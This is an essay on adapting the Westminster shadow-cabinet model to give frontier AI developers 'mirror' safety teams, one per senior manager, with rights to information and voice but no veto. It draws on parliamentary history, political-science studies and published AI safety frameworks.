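# What the shadow cabinet suggests for safety teams inside AI developers

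## The shadow cabinet and the AI developer: the two sides of the comparison

A shadow cabinet is a group of senior opposition politicians, each of whom follows the work of one government minister, asks questions about it and criticises it. Shadow ministers don't run departments or command officials. The arrangement is found mainly in Westminster systems, the British-style parliaments of countries such as the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A company that develops advanced AI could copy part of it by assigning a small safety team to each senior manager, such as the head of training or security. The team would have a right to see that manager's plans and get answers about them, but no power to block them. Unlike a minister and a shadow minister, who belong to rival parties, the manager and the safety team would work for the same chief executive.

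### Cabinet, opposition and shadow cabinet

The cabinet is the UK government's senior decision-making body. The prime minister chairs it, and its other members include the chancellor of the exchequer (the finance minister) and every secretary of state (the most senior minister in a department). Ministers may argue in private, but under the rule of collective responsibility, each must keep to the cabinet's position once it is settled or resign. Individual ministers then do most of the work of carrying out the decision, because they hold the legal and financial powers, according to *Cabinet*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a London think tank.

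A portfolio is the area of government that one minister answers for, such as health, defence or transport. Some questions involve several portfolios, but for most decisions Parliament can call on a single minister to explain.

UK Parliament's *Opposition (The)* defines the Official Opposition as the largest party in the House of Commons that is not in government. Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, adds that the party must be prepared to take office if the government resigns (quoted in a Hansard Society briefing). The party is formally called His Majesty's Loyal Opposition. Its members attack ministers without disputing the Crown's authority or the government's right to govern. The Institute for Government's *Official opposition* lists its traditional tasks as opposing, criticising and seeking to replace the government.

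The Leader of the Opposition chooses the shadow cabinet to mirror the real one, and each member's job is to challenge a counterpart in the government. UK Parliament's *Shadow Cabinet* describes it as the "alternative government-in-waiting". Since 31 August 2026, for instance, the Conservative Andrew Griffith has been shadow chancellor, opposite Labour's chancellor, John Healey. Shadow ministers also develop their own party's policies, and they can hope to get the government post they shadow. Most of Keir Starmer's shadow cabinet kept the same brief when Labour won the 2024 election, according to the Institute for Government's *Shadow cabinet*, though a new prime minister can assign the posts differently.

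Three features of this arrangement could carry over to a company. Each minister has one shadow, so every portfolio has somebody responsible for knowing it. The shadow has no executive power, so a shadow health secretary cannot sign an order or spend the department's money. The public pays for part of the work, in the Commons mainly through a grant called Short Money, so that a party out of office can afford researchers.

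### How a frontier AI developer is arranged

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its board of directors typically appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the company through senior managers. Who has authority over the board varies between developers. Under the structure OpenAI announced in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation appoints the operating company's directors and can replace them at any time. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member of the foundation's board.

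An AI developer's chief executive corresponds roughly to the prime minister, and its senior managers to the ministers. The board, like Parliament, can remove the chief executive, but it has no rival party waiting to take over.

An executive function, the company's equivalent of a cabinet portfolio, is a part of the developer that one senior manager runs. Eight of these functions cover most of the work that matters for safety.

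| Executive function | What its manager runs |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | The first large stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text and other data |
| Post-training | Later training that turns the raw model into a usable assistant or agent and shapes its conduct |
| Evaluation | Tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, including tests for dangerous abilities |
| Internal use | The company's own use of its models, often before release, for tasks such as coding and research |
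| Security | Protection of data, company systems and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) |
| Computing infrastructure | Chips and data centres, and the division of computing time among teams |
| Product release | The launch of a model to customers: its date, form of access and safeguards |
| Policy | Dealings with governments and positions on regulation |

A company's actual organisation chart may differ from this table. The way leading laboratories structure their training teams is "a closely guarded secret", according to Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an AI research newsletter article based on off-the-record conversations with laboratory leaders. Internal use probably fits the table least neatly, because staff in every department may work with an unreleased model and a developer may have no single manager who answers for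 all of them.

The article describes pretraining as traditionally a few very large runs a year, with improvements saved up for each, whereas post-training can take in improvements almost continuously. Someone watching a pretraining team would therefore have a few big decisions to examine and time to prepare. Watching post-training would be harder to plan for, because the model may have changed since last week.

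Interconnects also provides grounds for an objection. It recommends small core teams and free movement of information, and warns that extra organisational complexity makes good research less likely to come together in a finished model. The warning is about internal politics and managers who hold up releases, not safety teams. But eight new teams with a right to ask questions would add meetings and paperwork, and the people answering would often be the ones the company can least spare.

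### Where the safety decisions fall

A developer's staff may have been using a model for some time before the company decides whether it is safe to release publicly. Developers' own safety policies start earlier than that decision. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The paper's examples of when companies schedule tests include during training, before deployment and after deployment. It also lists commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before the safeguards for them are ready.

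OpenAI's publications from 2026 show where the points lie at one company. The earliest is in training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI presented this as a goal it was working towards, with early guidelines.

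The developer next decides whether to keep developing a model and whether to let staff use it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, makes both decisions subject to approval, where they apply, along with deployment. Approval depends on whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. The framework is concerned with severe risks, such as a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, also treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release, with its own alignment tests and monitoring.

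Under the May framework, OpenAI must decide every six months whether to update the risk reports on its most capable models, even after their release. A serious incident can force a new assessment sooner.

These points belong to different managers. The head of post-training is close to the decision to continue a run, and the head of product is close to the launch. Other choices may never reach a formal checkpoint, such as how many days the evaluators get with a finished model, how much computing time goes to safety tests, and which staff can copy the weights. A committee that meets when a model is ready for release may see only the results of these choices, or nothing of them. A team that follows one function all year has a better chance of noticing them while somebody can still change them. This is the main reason the parliamentary practice of assigning a watcher to each portfolio might be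 worth copying.

### What a mirror team could have

A mirror team is a safety team that scrutinises one executive function but has no power to run or stop it. A company might give such a team four different things, which people often confuse when they argue about "independent oversight". Suppose the manager responsible for product releases plans to launch a model on Friday.

- With information, the team sees the test results, the known faults and the launch plan while the plan can still change.
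- With voice, the team can put questions to the manager, get an answer by a deadline and place an objection on record where the chief executive or the board will read it. The manager may then launch on Friday anyway.
- With delay, the team can move the launch back by a fixed period, say a week. After that the manager decides.
- With a veto, the team can stop the launch, and the manager cannot overrule it.

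A mirror team has rights to information and voice, which together can be called scrutiny rights, but it has no veto. The power to delay a decision is a borderline case. One short postponement leaves the decision with the manager, but a team that can renew the postponement every week effectively has a veto. Even a one-week delay may put the developer at a disadvantage when a competitor is about to release its own model, so managers would probably resist it.

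A team needs information to use its voice effectively. If it first hears of the launch on Thursday evening, it can object, but it will have little to base its objection on. A recorded objection can stop a launch even when the team has no veto, because the manager may well back down if directors take the objection seriously. Unlike a veto, though, an objection still lets a manager go ahead if they are willing to answer for the decision.

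Companies already use some of these powers separately. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards but has no veto, since the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. The group advises on the company's frontier models as a whole, while a mirror team would follow one manager's work.

The main difficulty with the comparison is that safety employees work for the company they scrutinise. A shadow minister belongs to a rival party, owes the post to that party's leader and ultimately answers to voters. The minister cannot sack the shadow, who gains if the minister's failures come to light. A safety employee has a salary, colleagues and perhaps shares at the company, and depends for promotion on the same senior people whose plans the job is to criticise. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) describes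 a trade-off for ethics boards made up of employees: they get information more easily and understand the company better, but senior management can disband them, they find it much harder to be adversarial, and their members have less protection if they argue for unwelcome measures. Shadow ministers are in nearly the opposite position. Their right to attack is secure, but the Institute for Government notes that they usually have little contact with the civil servants who know what is going on. A mirror team would therefore start with better information than a shadow minister but less security.

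### Earlier proposals

Nobody appears to have published this exact proposal. A few searches of research preprints and the wider web, most recently in December 2026, found no design for an AI developer modeled on the shadow cabinet or the loyal opposition, though one may exist under another name. Several writers have proposed similar ideas starting from other fields, mostly corporate risk management.

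The three lines of defense scheme is the oldest of these ideas, and large companies in other industries use it widely. Operational managers handle the risks in their own work, specialist risk staff support and challenge them, and an internal audit unit checks whether the arrangement works. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies the scheme to AI companies and stresses that internal audit should be independent of management and report directly to the board's audit committee. That reporting line is one answer to the question of whom a monitoring team should work for. The paper also discusses complaints from other industries that internal auditors step in too late and side with the managers they should be monitoring. It argues that neither fault seems inherent in internal audit, but advises AI companies to take steps against both. The same complaints would apply to mirror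 teams. A team that follows a function day to day should be less likely to step in late, but it may be more likely to side with the function's manager because it will see that manager so often.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) concerns a single project, under government oversight, to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. The paper proposes internal audit, a dedicated risk-monitoring team, and a required safety case before each new stage of development. At the top of the project, a board of technical experts would have legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models, a power that goes well beyond scrutiny rights.

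Real companies have put little of this in writing. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored developers' published safety frameworks and found that most described no independent oversight of safety decisions. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver, at 90% each, scored above 25% for having a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety. The scores measure what companies document, so a developer that has a capable risk officer but doesn't mention the role in its framework would also score 0% for having one.

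*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which deals with the use of AI systems inside the companies that build them, makes the proposal closest to a mirror team. It recommends an Internal Deployment Team, possibly a new one that only supervises this use, and an oversight board that the company could staff with independent outside experts. This would give one of the eight functions a dedicated overseer and leave the other seven without one.

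## One shadow for each minister: how the matching works

Anyone who assigns a watcher to every function must first decide where each function begins and ends. Westminster oppositions mostly leave that to the prime minister, who decides which departments exist. The Leader of the Opposition then appoints a shadow minister for each department.

### Who makes the match

Leaders of the Opposition can depart from the government's list of posts. The Institute for Government notes that an opposition sometimes creates a post for a subject it wants to highlight. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, made Neil O'Brien shadow minister for policy renewal and development in July 2025, although the government has no such minister. In 2023 Keir Starmer's shadow cabinet had members for mental health and for international development, neither of whom had an equivalent in government.

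The leader has not always been free to choose shadow ministers. Labour MPs used to elect part of their shadow cabinet, until the party ended the practice in 2011. According to the Institute for Government's *Preparing a shadow ministerial team for office*, a study of the changes of government in 1997 and 2010, these elections caused some of the upheaval when Tony Blair took power. Blair had to give shadow posts to MPs who were not natural allies, and he demoted several of them when he entered government.

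### Why oppositions began to copy the cabinet

The shadow cabinet began in nineteenth-century Britain as an informal gathering of senior opposition members to discuss what the government was doing and how to respond. Bateman's *In the shadows*, a monograph for Australia's Parliamentary Library, draws on two older British histories. In Bateman's account, the main step towards the modern form came when oppositions realised that they should present themselves as an alternative government, which meant showing who would hold each ministry.

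Eggers and Spirling (2016), in *The Shadow Cabinet in Westminster Systems*, tested two explanations of when and why the shadow cabinet emerged. Under the "procedural" theory, it solved a problem of organisation inside the House of Commons, so it should have appeared before the Second Reform Act of 1867 gave the vote to many working-class men in the towns. Under the "competition" theory, the wider franchise prompted it, so it should have taken shape after the Act.

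Because the early shadow cabinet was informal, Eggers and Spirling had to infer its membership. They collected almost a million utterances from Commons debates between 1832 and 1915 and looked for bursts in the use of particular words, using a method the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg published in 2002. The method treats a stream of text as switching between a slow state, in which a word appears at its ordinary rate, and a fast state, in which it appears much more often. Each switch carries a penalty, so a few chance repetitions don't count as a burst. A member who repeatedly uses words as they burst is probably helping to decide what the House talks about, as a leading spokesperson would.

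Eggers and Spirling concluded that the competition theory fits the evidence better. As voters increasingly chose between parties, the opposition reorganised itself to mirror the cabinet. The measure is indirect, since a forceful backbencher with no formal role might also set off bursts. Party organisation was also growing in those decades, so it is harder to attribute the change to the franchise alone. But if the conclusion is right, oppositions copied the cabinet largely because it helped them compete for votes. An AI developer's mirror teams don't compete with its managers for votes, so the company would have to set up the matching deliberately and maintain it for the sake of scrutiny alone.

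Australia's federal Labor Party adopted the system in May 1965. After what a newspaper called a bitter debate, its MPs and senators voted 38 to 26 for a shadow ministry of 25, with a portfolio for each member. Until then, its opposition executive had 14 members (four parliamentary leaders and ten elected colleagues), and 17 committees worked on policy. Supporters argued that the change would train members for office and that every minister would feel the effect of a specialised opponent. Opponents feared that the leader would come under pressure to appoint unsuitable people. By 1965, Labor in New South Wales had used a similar system for about three decades.

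### When a prime minister redraws the departments

A prime minister can merge, split or abolish departments, and the opposition then has to decide whether to change its shadow posts to match. In July 2026, for example, Andy Burnham became UK prime minister and within days broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak had created in 2023. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), science and innovation joined the business department, while telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

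Badenoch did not rearrange the Conservative team until 31 August, so for about six weeks Julia Lopez was shadow secretary of state for a department that no longer existed. Parliament is normally in recess for most of August, so the mismatch probably did little harm. In the reshuffle, Claire Coutinho became shadow secretary for the enlarged business department, with Lopez covering the post during Coutinho's maternity leave. The party then added a shadow minister for AI to its Cabinet Office team.

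A mismatch can do more damage when the opposition is about to take power. After winning in 1997, Blair created a large Department of the Environment, Transport and the Regions for John Prescott, the deputy prime minister. Three other members of the shadow cabinet had covered its subjects in opposition, and Prescott had covered none of them. Because Blair had kept the plan from the public before the election, the senior official at the environment department had to meet Prescott outside London so that Frank Dobson, still officially the shadow environment secretary, would not find out. By 1999 Blair was working out how to dissolve the new department. The Institute for Government concludes that oppositions should by default match their posts to the departments they plan to have in office.

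### What matching gains

The simplest benefit is that every minister has a known opponent. Bateman connects this with the growing complexity of government since the middle of the twentieth century. Opposition members could not ask the civil service for research, and they could no longer all plausibly speak with knowledge about everything. With one spokesperson for each portfolio, journalists know whom to ask, and the party is less likely to contradict itself. Appointing someone doesn't guarantee effort, though. Billy Snedden, who led Australia's Liberal opposition in the 1970s, made each shadow minister the chair of a policy committee and later recalled that some of them paid almost no attention to theirs. A developer could have a known watcher for each manager even if it reorganised its teams every few months, as long as somebody kept the list up to date.

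Matching also gives shadow ministers time to learn their subject. Jack Straw shadowed the home secretary for about three years before 1997 and told the Institute for Government that Labour had "stress-tested" its planned reforms. Officials had seen the material at least six months before the election. David Blunkett, the shadow education and employment secretary, met the department's top official every six weeks from the summer of 1996. Michael Gove spent three years on the schools brief and published a white paper on reform six months after the 2010 election.

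Labour's health team had no such continuity. The party changed its shadow health secretary at every reshuffle from 1994, then appointed yet another person as health secretary in 1997. Alan Milburn, a health minister in that government, later blamed this turnover for the department's early problems. Health was an extreme case, but ministers commonly joined departments they had not been shadowing. Excluding Prescott's new department, this was true of 43% of the 1997 ministers for whom the Institute had data.

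Late changes were especially wasteful. David Cameron reshuffled the Conservative shadow cabinet in 2009, just over a year before the election, and none of the people he moved received the post he had moved them to shadow. The Institute for Government points out that new shadow ministers like to shape policy their own way, so their predecessors' work may go to waste. Turnover also disrupts shadow ministers' relations with colleagues and with people outside Parliament. The Institute advises leaders to avoid major changes in the 12 months before an expected election.

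It is unclear how much long service as a shadow helps a minister. The ministers of 1997 who had shadowed their posts for longest also tended to last longer in them, but Blair may have left the strongest people in place before and after the election. Andrew Lansley shadowed health for seven years, then proved unwilling to adapt a plan for restructuring the National Health Service when civil servants advised it, and Cameron removed him from the department in 2012. Theresa May had not been shadowing the Home Office but learned the brief quickly. All these cases concern how well people governed. Experience seems likely to improve scrutiny too, but the Institute did not measure that.

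Knowledge built over years would be the hardest gain to keep at a developer that reorganised every few months. A mirror team that changed subject each time might never get far beyond the basics, so it would do better to follow the work. For example, a team that understood post-training could keep watching that work when the company gave it to another manager.

The last benefit is that shadow ministers can prepare for office. They can hold "access talks" with the senior officials they may soon direct, typically starting 6 to 18 months before an election. Voters also get a preview of their possible ministers. In Australia's 2007 campaign, ministers debated their shadows, and the Labor leader, Kevin Rudd, said in advance who would hold the main economic posts.

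Robert Menzies, the founder of Australia's Liberal Party and a long-serving prime minister, argued in a 1970 memoir that this restricts a new prime minister, who needs to choose freely and will be embarrassed if a shadow minister has to be left out. Harriet Harman, whom Blair removed from the cabinet in the first reshuffle, in July 1998, instead wanted leaders to settle the posts in advance so that people could prepare. This disagreement matters little to an AI developer, even one that reorganises often, because a mirror team isn't meant to take over the function it watches.

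### What matching costs

An opposition needs a lot of people to match a government post by post. The Institute for Government counts 70 of the 118 Conservative MPs in 97 roles on Badenoch's front bench, and 22 of those 70 have more than one shadow ministerial role. A developer would face the same difficulty, and frequent reorganisation would make it worse because the company would have to keep finding people who understood the new functions well enough to question their managers.

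Menzies considered the loss of breadth a more serious objection than the loss of a free hand. Time in opposition gives members a chance to learn to debate many subjects and contribute to general policy, and a member tied to one portfolio has less of that chance. Frequent reorganisations might reduce this loss at an AI developer, because staff who moved between functions would see more of the company, though they would know each part less well.

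Every change to the departments also makes some of the opposition's preparation obsolete. DSIT lasted just over three years, and the earlier Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills about two, according to Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s demise need not be a disaster*. At a developer that reorganised every few months, a mirror team would go through several such changes in the time a shadow minister went through one.

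The drawback that matters most for safety is that a shadow cabinet copies the government's division of work. If no minister clearly answers for a problem, no shadow minister may be watching it either. UK AI policy after July 2026 is an example. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reports how Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of the Government Digital Service, described the new arrangement. The culture department would oversee the government's AI incubator, which builds AI tools for public services. The business department would take on AI adoption and preparedness, and the prime minister's new central unit would take on the AI Security Institute.

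Burnham did promote the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, to attend cabinet. But Ball found it unclear how much of this work Narayan would oversee day to day, and warned that AI policy might be spread too thinly for anyone to grasp. Dunlop makes a similar complaint in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government. DSIT was able to consider AI as a whole, alongside other technologies and the government's digital strategy. The AI minister now has duties in two departments, and neither runs the Government Digital Service, which includes the incubator.

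Suppose a tool built by the incubator gives people wrong advice about their benefits. The culture secretary answers for the incubator, the Cabinet Office for AI use across the public sector, and the work and pensions secretary for the benefits. Each could plausibly say the fault lay mainly with another department. The Conservatives have matched their posts to the new departments, so each shadow could also assume that a colleague was dealing with the problem.

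The government justified the change by arguing that technology underlies all industry, culture and public services, so it belongs in the departments that deal with them. A single technology department can also become isolated, and DSIT struggled at first to influence the rest of government. *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (Trendall, 2026) reports a different concern from Chi Onwurah, who chairs the parliamentary committee that oversaw DSIT. She feared that the receiving departments might lack the capacity to give their new subjects enough attention. All these critics were writing or speaking soon after the announcement, so they were predicting problems that they had little chance to observe.

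In principle the shadow cabinet could catch such problems when it meets as a group, but it may have little time to do so. The British political scientist R.M. Punnett, whose 1973 book Bateman cites, found that the shadow cabinet spent between two-thirds and three-quarters of its meeting time on organisation, such as who would speak on a bill. Bateman thinks this fits Australia less well, because other opposition groups there have taken over some of that work.

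An AI developer would also risk gaps, and the risk would probably be greater, because each reorganisation could leave a task without an owner before anyone had noticed the gaps from the last one. Internal use of an unreleased model could easily fall into such a gap, since it may have no single manager to begin with. A company that only assigned one mirror team to each senior manager could leave that use unmonitored.

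Oppositions partly remedy this with posts like O'Brien's, which have no counterpart in government. The Institute for Government is wary of such posts because their holders need new jobs if the party wins, which adds to the disruption of taking office. That objection doesn't apply to a developer, because a mirror team will never take office. A developer could match most of its mirror teams to managers and still give one team a problem that no manager owns.

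## Scrutiny without executive power: what shadow ministers can achieve

A shadow minister who knows a portfolio well still has to get facts out of the government and give ministers a reason to care about criticism. The rules of the House of Commons help with both by guaranteeing the Official Opposition many chances to speak and ask questions, but they give it very little access to government documents.

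### What a shadow minister can use

Most MPs have to compete for a chance to question a minister, but the Speaker, who chairs the Commons, gives shadow ministers some precedence. The Hansard Society's *Back to Business* (2024) sets out the Official Opposition's entitlements, some of which are written rules and some only custom.

| Occasion | What the Official Opposition gets |
|---|---|
| Oral questions | Shadow ministers can usually put some follow-up questions when their department's ministers answer in the chamber. The Leader of the Opposition may ask the prime minister up to six questions at Prime Minister's Questions. |
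| Urgent questions | If the Speaker grants one, a minister must come and respond. The shadow minister gets two minutes to the minister's three. |
| Ministerial statements | The shadow minister replies for up to five minutes, after a statement of up to ten. |
| Opposition days | The party chooses the motion for debate on 17 days in each parliamentary session. |
| Amendments | The Speaker gives priority to the party's amendments to bills and motions. |
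| No-confidence motions | By convention, the government promptly finds time to debate one from the Leader of the Opposition. |

Shadow ministers can also vote, like any other member. A government with a majority can normally outvote them, so they need help from the government's own MPs to win.

Written questions are less visible than any of these but produce far more answers. Any MP can send them to a department. The government aims to answer 85% on time, according to the Procedure Committee, the group of MPs that monitors the replies. On time means within five working days, or by the day the MP has named. The Hansard Society's *Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026) reports that by late 2025 MPs were asking more than 600 written questions per sitting day, over twice the long-term average.

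Ministers can answer a question on time without giving the information requested. In the Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Alex Burghart, who was then shadowing the Cabinet Office minister Darren Jones, said his team had spent about five months asking what the government had bought with the budget for refurbishing Downing Street. After ministers repeatedly declined to say, the team made a freedom of information request, as any member of the public could have done, and got the details. Burghart accepted that ministers may withhold some things, such as legal advice or policy still in preparation, but objected that they often refused without giving a public-interest reason. An MP who receives an empty answer can only ask again, without the right of appeal that freedom of information law gives to people whose requests are refused.

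Burghart had a party interest in making the government look secretive. But Wendy Chamberlain, the Liberal Democrats' chief whip, told the same hearing that her party's spokespeople were also making more freedom of information requests because of poor answers. She had asked the energy department about fuel costs for fishing boats, and it replied about fuel for drivers.

The opposition can misuse written questions too. In 2026 evidence published by UK Parliament, one speaker called it "a bit of a trick in opposition" to submit as many written questions as possible, partly to tire the government out. A mirror team could wear down a manager in the same way if it could ask unlimited questions, or be worn down itself if the manager could always answer vaguely. So a company copying this arrangement would need a rule on what counts as an answer and someone to appeal to, as well as a deadline.

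### What the government keeps to itself

The civil service works for the government of the day. A shadow minister has no general right to see the advice, drafts and costings that officials give the minister, and officials do not normally meet opposition MPs.

Access talks are the main exception. The Institute for Government's *Access talks with the civil service* explains that the Leader of the Opposition asks for the talks in writing before a general election, and the prime minister is expected to agree. Ministers should know that the talks are happening but have no right to know what is discussed. Smaller departments tend to hold fewer than five meetings and larger ones about seven.

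Officials mainly listen. They can explain how the department works and ask what an opposition policy would involve, but official guidance bars them from giving policy advice. Individual officials have some discretion over what counts as advice. Ed Balls, who advised Gordon Brown when Brown was shadow chancellor, claimed that he met the Treasury's top official once or twice a week in the year before Labour's 1997 victory, for two or three hours each time.

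The prime minister decides when the talks start, and the time allowed before an election has varied a good deal. As prime minister, Brown allowed the Conservatives 15 months of talks before the 2010 election. Labour repeatedly asked for talks in 2018 and early 2019, in case of an early election, but the government refused because the next election was not due until 2022. It agreed in October 2019, two months before the election.

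Access talks with the civil service are meant to prepare people for office, so they do little for scrutiny. *Starmer clears civil service access talks with Labour leadership candidates* (Lago, 2026) reported that Keir Starmer, after resigning as prime minister, agreed in June 2026 to offer the talks to the candidates for the Labour leadership. The candidates belonged to the governing party and were in line to run the government within weeks. A mirror team will never be in that position, so it would need a right to information that doesn't depend on its prospects of taking charge.

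### Forcing papers into the open

An opposition can occasionally get internal government papers by winning a vote on a humble address. This is formally a request to the monarch, but in practice it is an instruction to ministers to hand over documents.

In February 2026, the Conservatives used an opposition day motion to demand the papers on Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to the United States, after new disclosures about his relationship with the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Labour had a large majority but did not try to defeat the motion. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Opposition Day Debate (17th Allotted Day) Lord Mandelson*, the two sides agreed on a government amendment. Papers that might affect national security or international relations would go first to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which would decide whether the government could publish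 them. TheyWorkForYou's *Lord Mandelson* (2026) records that the Commons then passed the motion without a vote.

The Institute for Government suggests that a majority may not protect a government from scrutiny, because backbenchers (MPs who hold no ministerial post) have become more willing to rebel, and voting against scrutiny can make them look like part of a cover-up. They don't always rebel, though. When opposition parties tried to refer Starmer to the committee that investigates breaches of Parliament's rules, MPs rejected the motion by 335 votes to 223.

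After the opposition won the vote, it was still unclear what it would get to see. Eight days later, Burghart asked an urgent question about what the government was doing in response to the motion, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026). Ministers published one batch of documents in March and another in June. By late June they had been in the Commons to discuss the matter 11 times, Jones said in Westminster Brief's *Lord Mandelson Humble Address* (2026). The exercise produced more than 1,500 pages and cost at least £1 million, but the Hansard Society questioned how much anyone had learned from it. The Hansard Society separately reported that the Intelligence and Security Committee had accused the government of improper redactions.

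Humble addresses fail more often than this case might suggest. In the 2017–19 session, the Leader of the Opposition proposed ten on opposition days, and the Commons agreed to four, according to the political news site PoliticsHome. After another motion, in November 2018, the government gave only a general account of legal advice that MPs had demanded in full, and the Commons found ministers in contempt the next month. PoliticsHome calls the device "fairly effective". A humble address needs debating time and a majority, and a mirror team would have neither unless the company's board agreed to act on its requests.

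### Better answers in exchange for weaker powers

Nineteenth-century oppositions had more power to obstruct a government than later ones did. The Commons then changed its rules to give ministers much more control over what it debates and when. It is puzzling that opposition members tolerated this.

In *Ministerial responsiveness in Westminster systems*, Eggers and Spirling (2014) studied about half a million speeches made between 1832 and 1915. They found that ministers became more responsive to opposition members in the same period that the government's control of the agenda grew most decisively, roughly the two decades up to 1902. In that year, Arthur Balfour's reforms, nicknamed the "railway timetable", gave Commons business a more fixed schedule.

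*Institutional Choices and House of Commons Debate, 1832-1915* (Spirling and Eggers, 2013), an earlier presentation of the research, describes a bargain in which oppositions gave up rights to start and amend business, which let governments work faster. In return, oppositions got more certain opportunities to hold ministers to account.

Eggers and Spirling measured responsiveness with a Markov chain, a model of a sequence in which the chance of each step depends on the one before it. For a debate, such a model can estimate how likely a minister is to speak after an opposition member. That would show whether ministers replied, but an evasive reply could count as much as a frank one.

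The timing is consistent with a bargain but doesn't prove there was one. Governments also had an urgent reason to tighten the rules in the 1880s, because Irish nationalist MPs were deliberately delaying business with long speeches. And an opposition that expected to govern soon may have been content to strengthen powers it would inherit.

If Eggers and Spirling are right, the history is somewhat encouraging for an AI developer. A manager might accept close questioning more readily from a team that could not delay a launch. But unlike Victorian oppositions, a new mirror team would have no powers of obstruction to trade, so the chief executive or the board would have to grant it the right to answers from the start.

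### Voting against a policy you would accept

Oppositions often vote against proposals that some of their members prefer to existing policy. Dewan and Spirling's *Strategic Opposition and Government Cohesion in Westminster Democracies* (2010) offers a mathematical model in which this makes sense, even though it can look like pure hostility.

In the model, each policy is a point on a line. Every member has a favourite point and prefers policies closer to it. The government makes one take-it-or-leave-it proposal, and if it fails, the existing policy stays. A member who votes sincerely supports any proposal at least as close to their favourite point as the existing policy is. But opposition members can also commit in advance to voting against whatever the government proposes.

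In this constructed example, a proposal needs votes from three of the five members to pass. The existing policy is at 0. The government's leader makes the proposal and most prefers 8.

| Member | Favourite point | Highest proposal the member would sincerely support |
|---|---|---|
| Government leader | 8 | 16 |
| Government member | 7 | 14 |
| Government member | 3.5 | 7 |
| Opposition member | 4.5 | 9 |
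| Opposition member | 2 | 4 |

If everyone votes sincerely, the leader proposes 8 and wins. The government members at 8 and 7 vote yes, and so does the opposition member at 4.5, who is closer to 8 (3.5 away) than to the existing policy (4.5 away). The leader doesn't need the vote of the reluctant government member at 3.5.

Now suppose the opposition member at 4.5 has promised to vote no whatever happens. The leader then needs the vote of the government member at 3.5, who will accept nothing above 7. So the leader proposes 7, which passes with three government votes. Total opposition has moderated the policy, since 7 is closer than 8 to 4.5, the middle position among the five. Both opposition members also prefer 7 to 8, even though they voted against it.

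The opposition's promise to vote no has to come before the proposal. Once 8 has been proposed, the opposition member at 4.5 would rather pass it than keep the existing policy, so a threat to vote no would not be believable without the earlier promise. Dewan and Spirling treat party discipline, or whipping, as the means of making that promise binding.

The tactic also needs the right degree of disagreement inside the government. If the reluctant government member were at 5, the leader could pass 8 on government votes alone and the opposition would be irrelevant. If that member were at 0.4, the leader could get only 0.8, which the opposition member at 4.5 likes even less than 8, so the opposition member would do better to vote sincerely. In Dewan and Spirling's simulations of large parliaments, total opposition likewise brought the greatest benefit when the parties overlapped to an intermediate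 degree.

A confidence vote can eliminate the benefit. If the leader makes the government's survival depend on passing the proposal, the member at 3.5 may accept 8 to stay in power.

Dewan and Spirling's evidence comes largely from Scotland. Between 1992 and 1997, when Labour and the Scottish National Party (SNP) were both in opposition in the House of Commons, they voted differently on 4% of bills. In the first Scottish Parliament, from 1999, Labour was in government and the SNP was the main opposition. The two parties disagreed 69% of the time, even though the building's designers had seated members in a semicircle to encourage cooperation. Their policies had hardly changed enough in two years to explain the difference.

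A simpler explanation is that parties oppose each other to look different to voters. Dewan and Spirling point out that members of the House of Lords, who never face election, also divided into government and opposition in the votes of 2001–2005. This weakens the electoral explanation, but the Lords don't fit the model perfectly either. Party whips have little power over peers, so it is unclear how peers would bind themselves in advance. Party loyalty might explain much of their voting.

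Opposing everything would be a poor tactic for a mirror team. The leader in the example changed the proposal because a vote was no longer available. A manager who doesn't need the safety team's vote loses nothing when the team objects to every launch, and would soon learn to expect the objections and ignore them.

### Is it only theatre?

If oppositions nearly always lose votes, their attacks on ministers may be only a performance for the cameras. Dunleavy (2017) gives good evidence for this view in *How effective is the Westminster Parliament in scrutinising central government policy-making*, reporting that fewer than 1% of amendments from outside the government succeed when MPs examine bills in detail. Dunleavy is also scathing about opposition day debates on the budget, which he says are really about whatever issue is convenient for attacking the government.

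But the person who formally proposes an amendment may not be the one who prompted it. Dunleavy cites research by Russell and Cowley, who examined more than 4,360 amendments. Nearly three-quarters of the government's amendments were technical and had little effect on policy. Of those that did change policy, 117 (over 60%) could be traced to parliamentarians outside the government. Usually one of them had proposed a change and withdrawn it after a minister promised to reconsider. Not all of these parliamentarians were in opposition parties, so the figure overstates what shadow ministers achieved. Dunleavy still considers the effect modest and thinks some other European legislatures deliberate more carefully.

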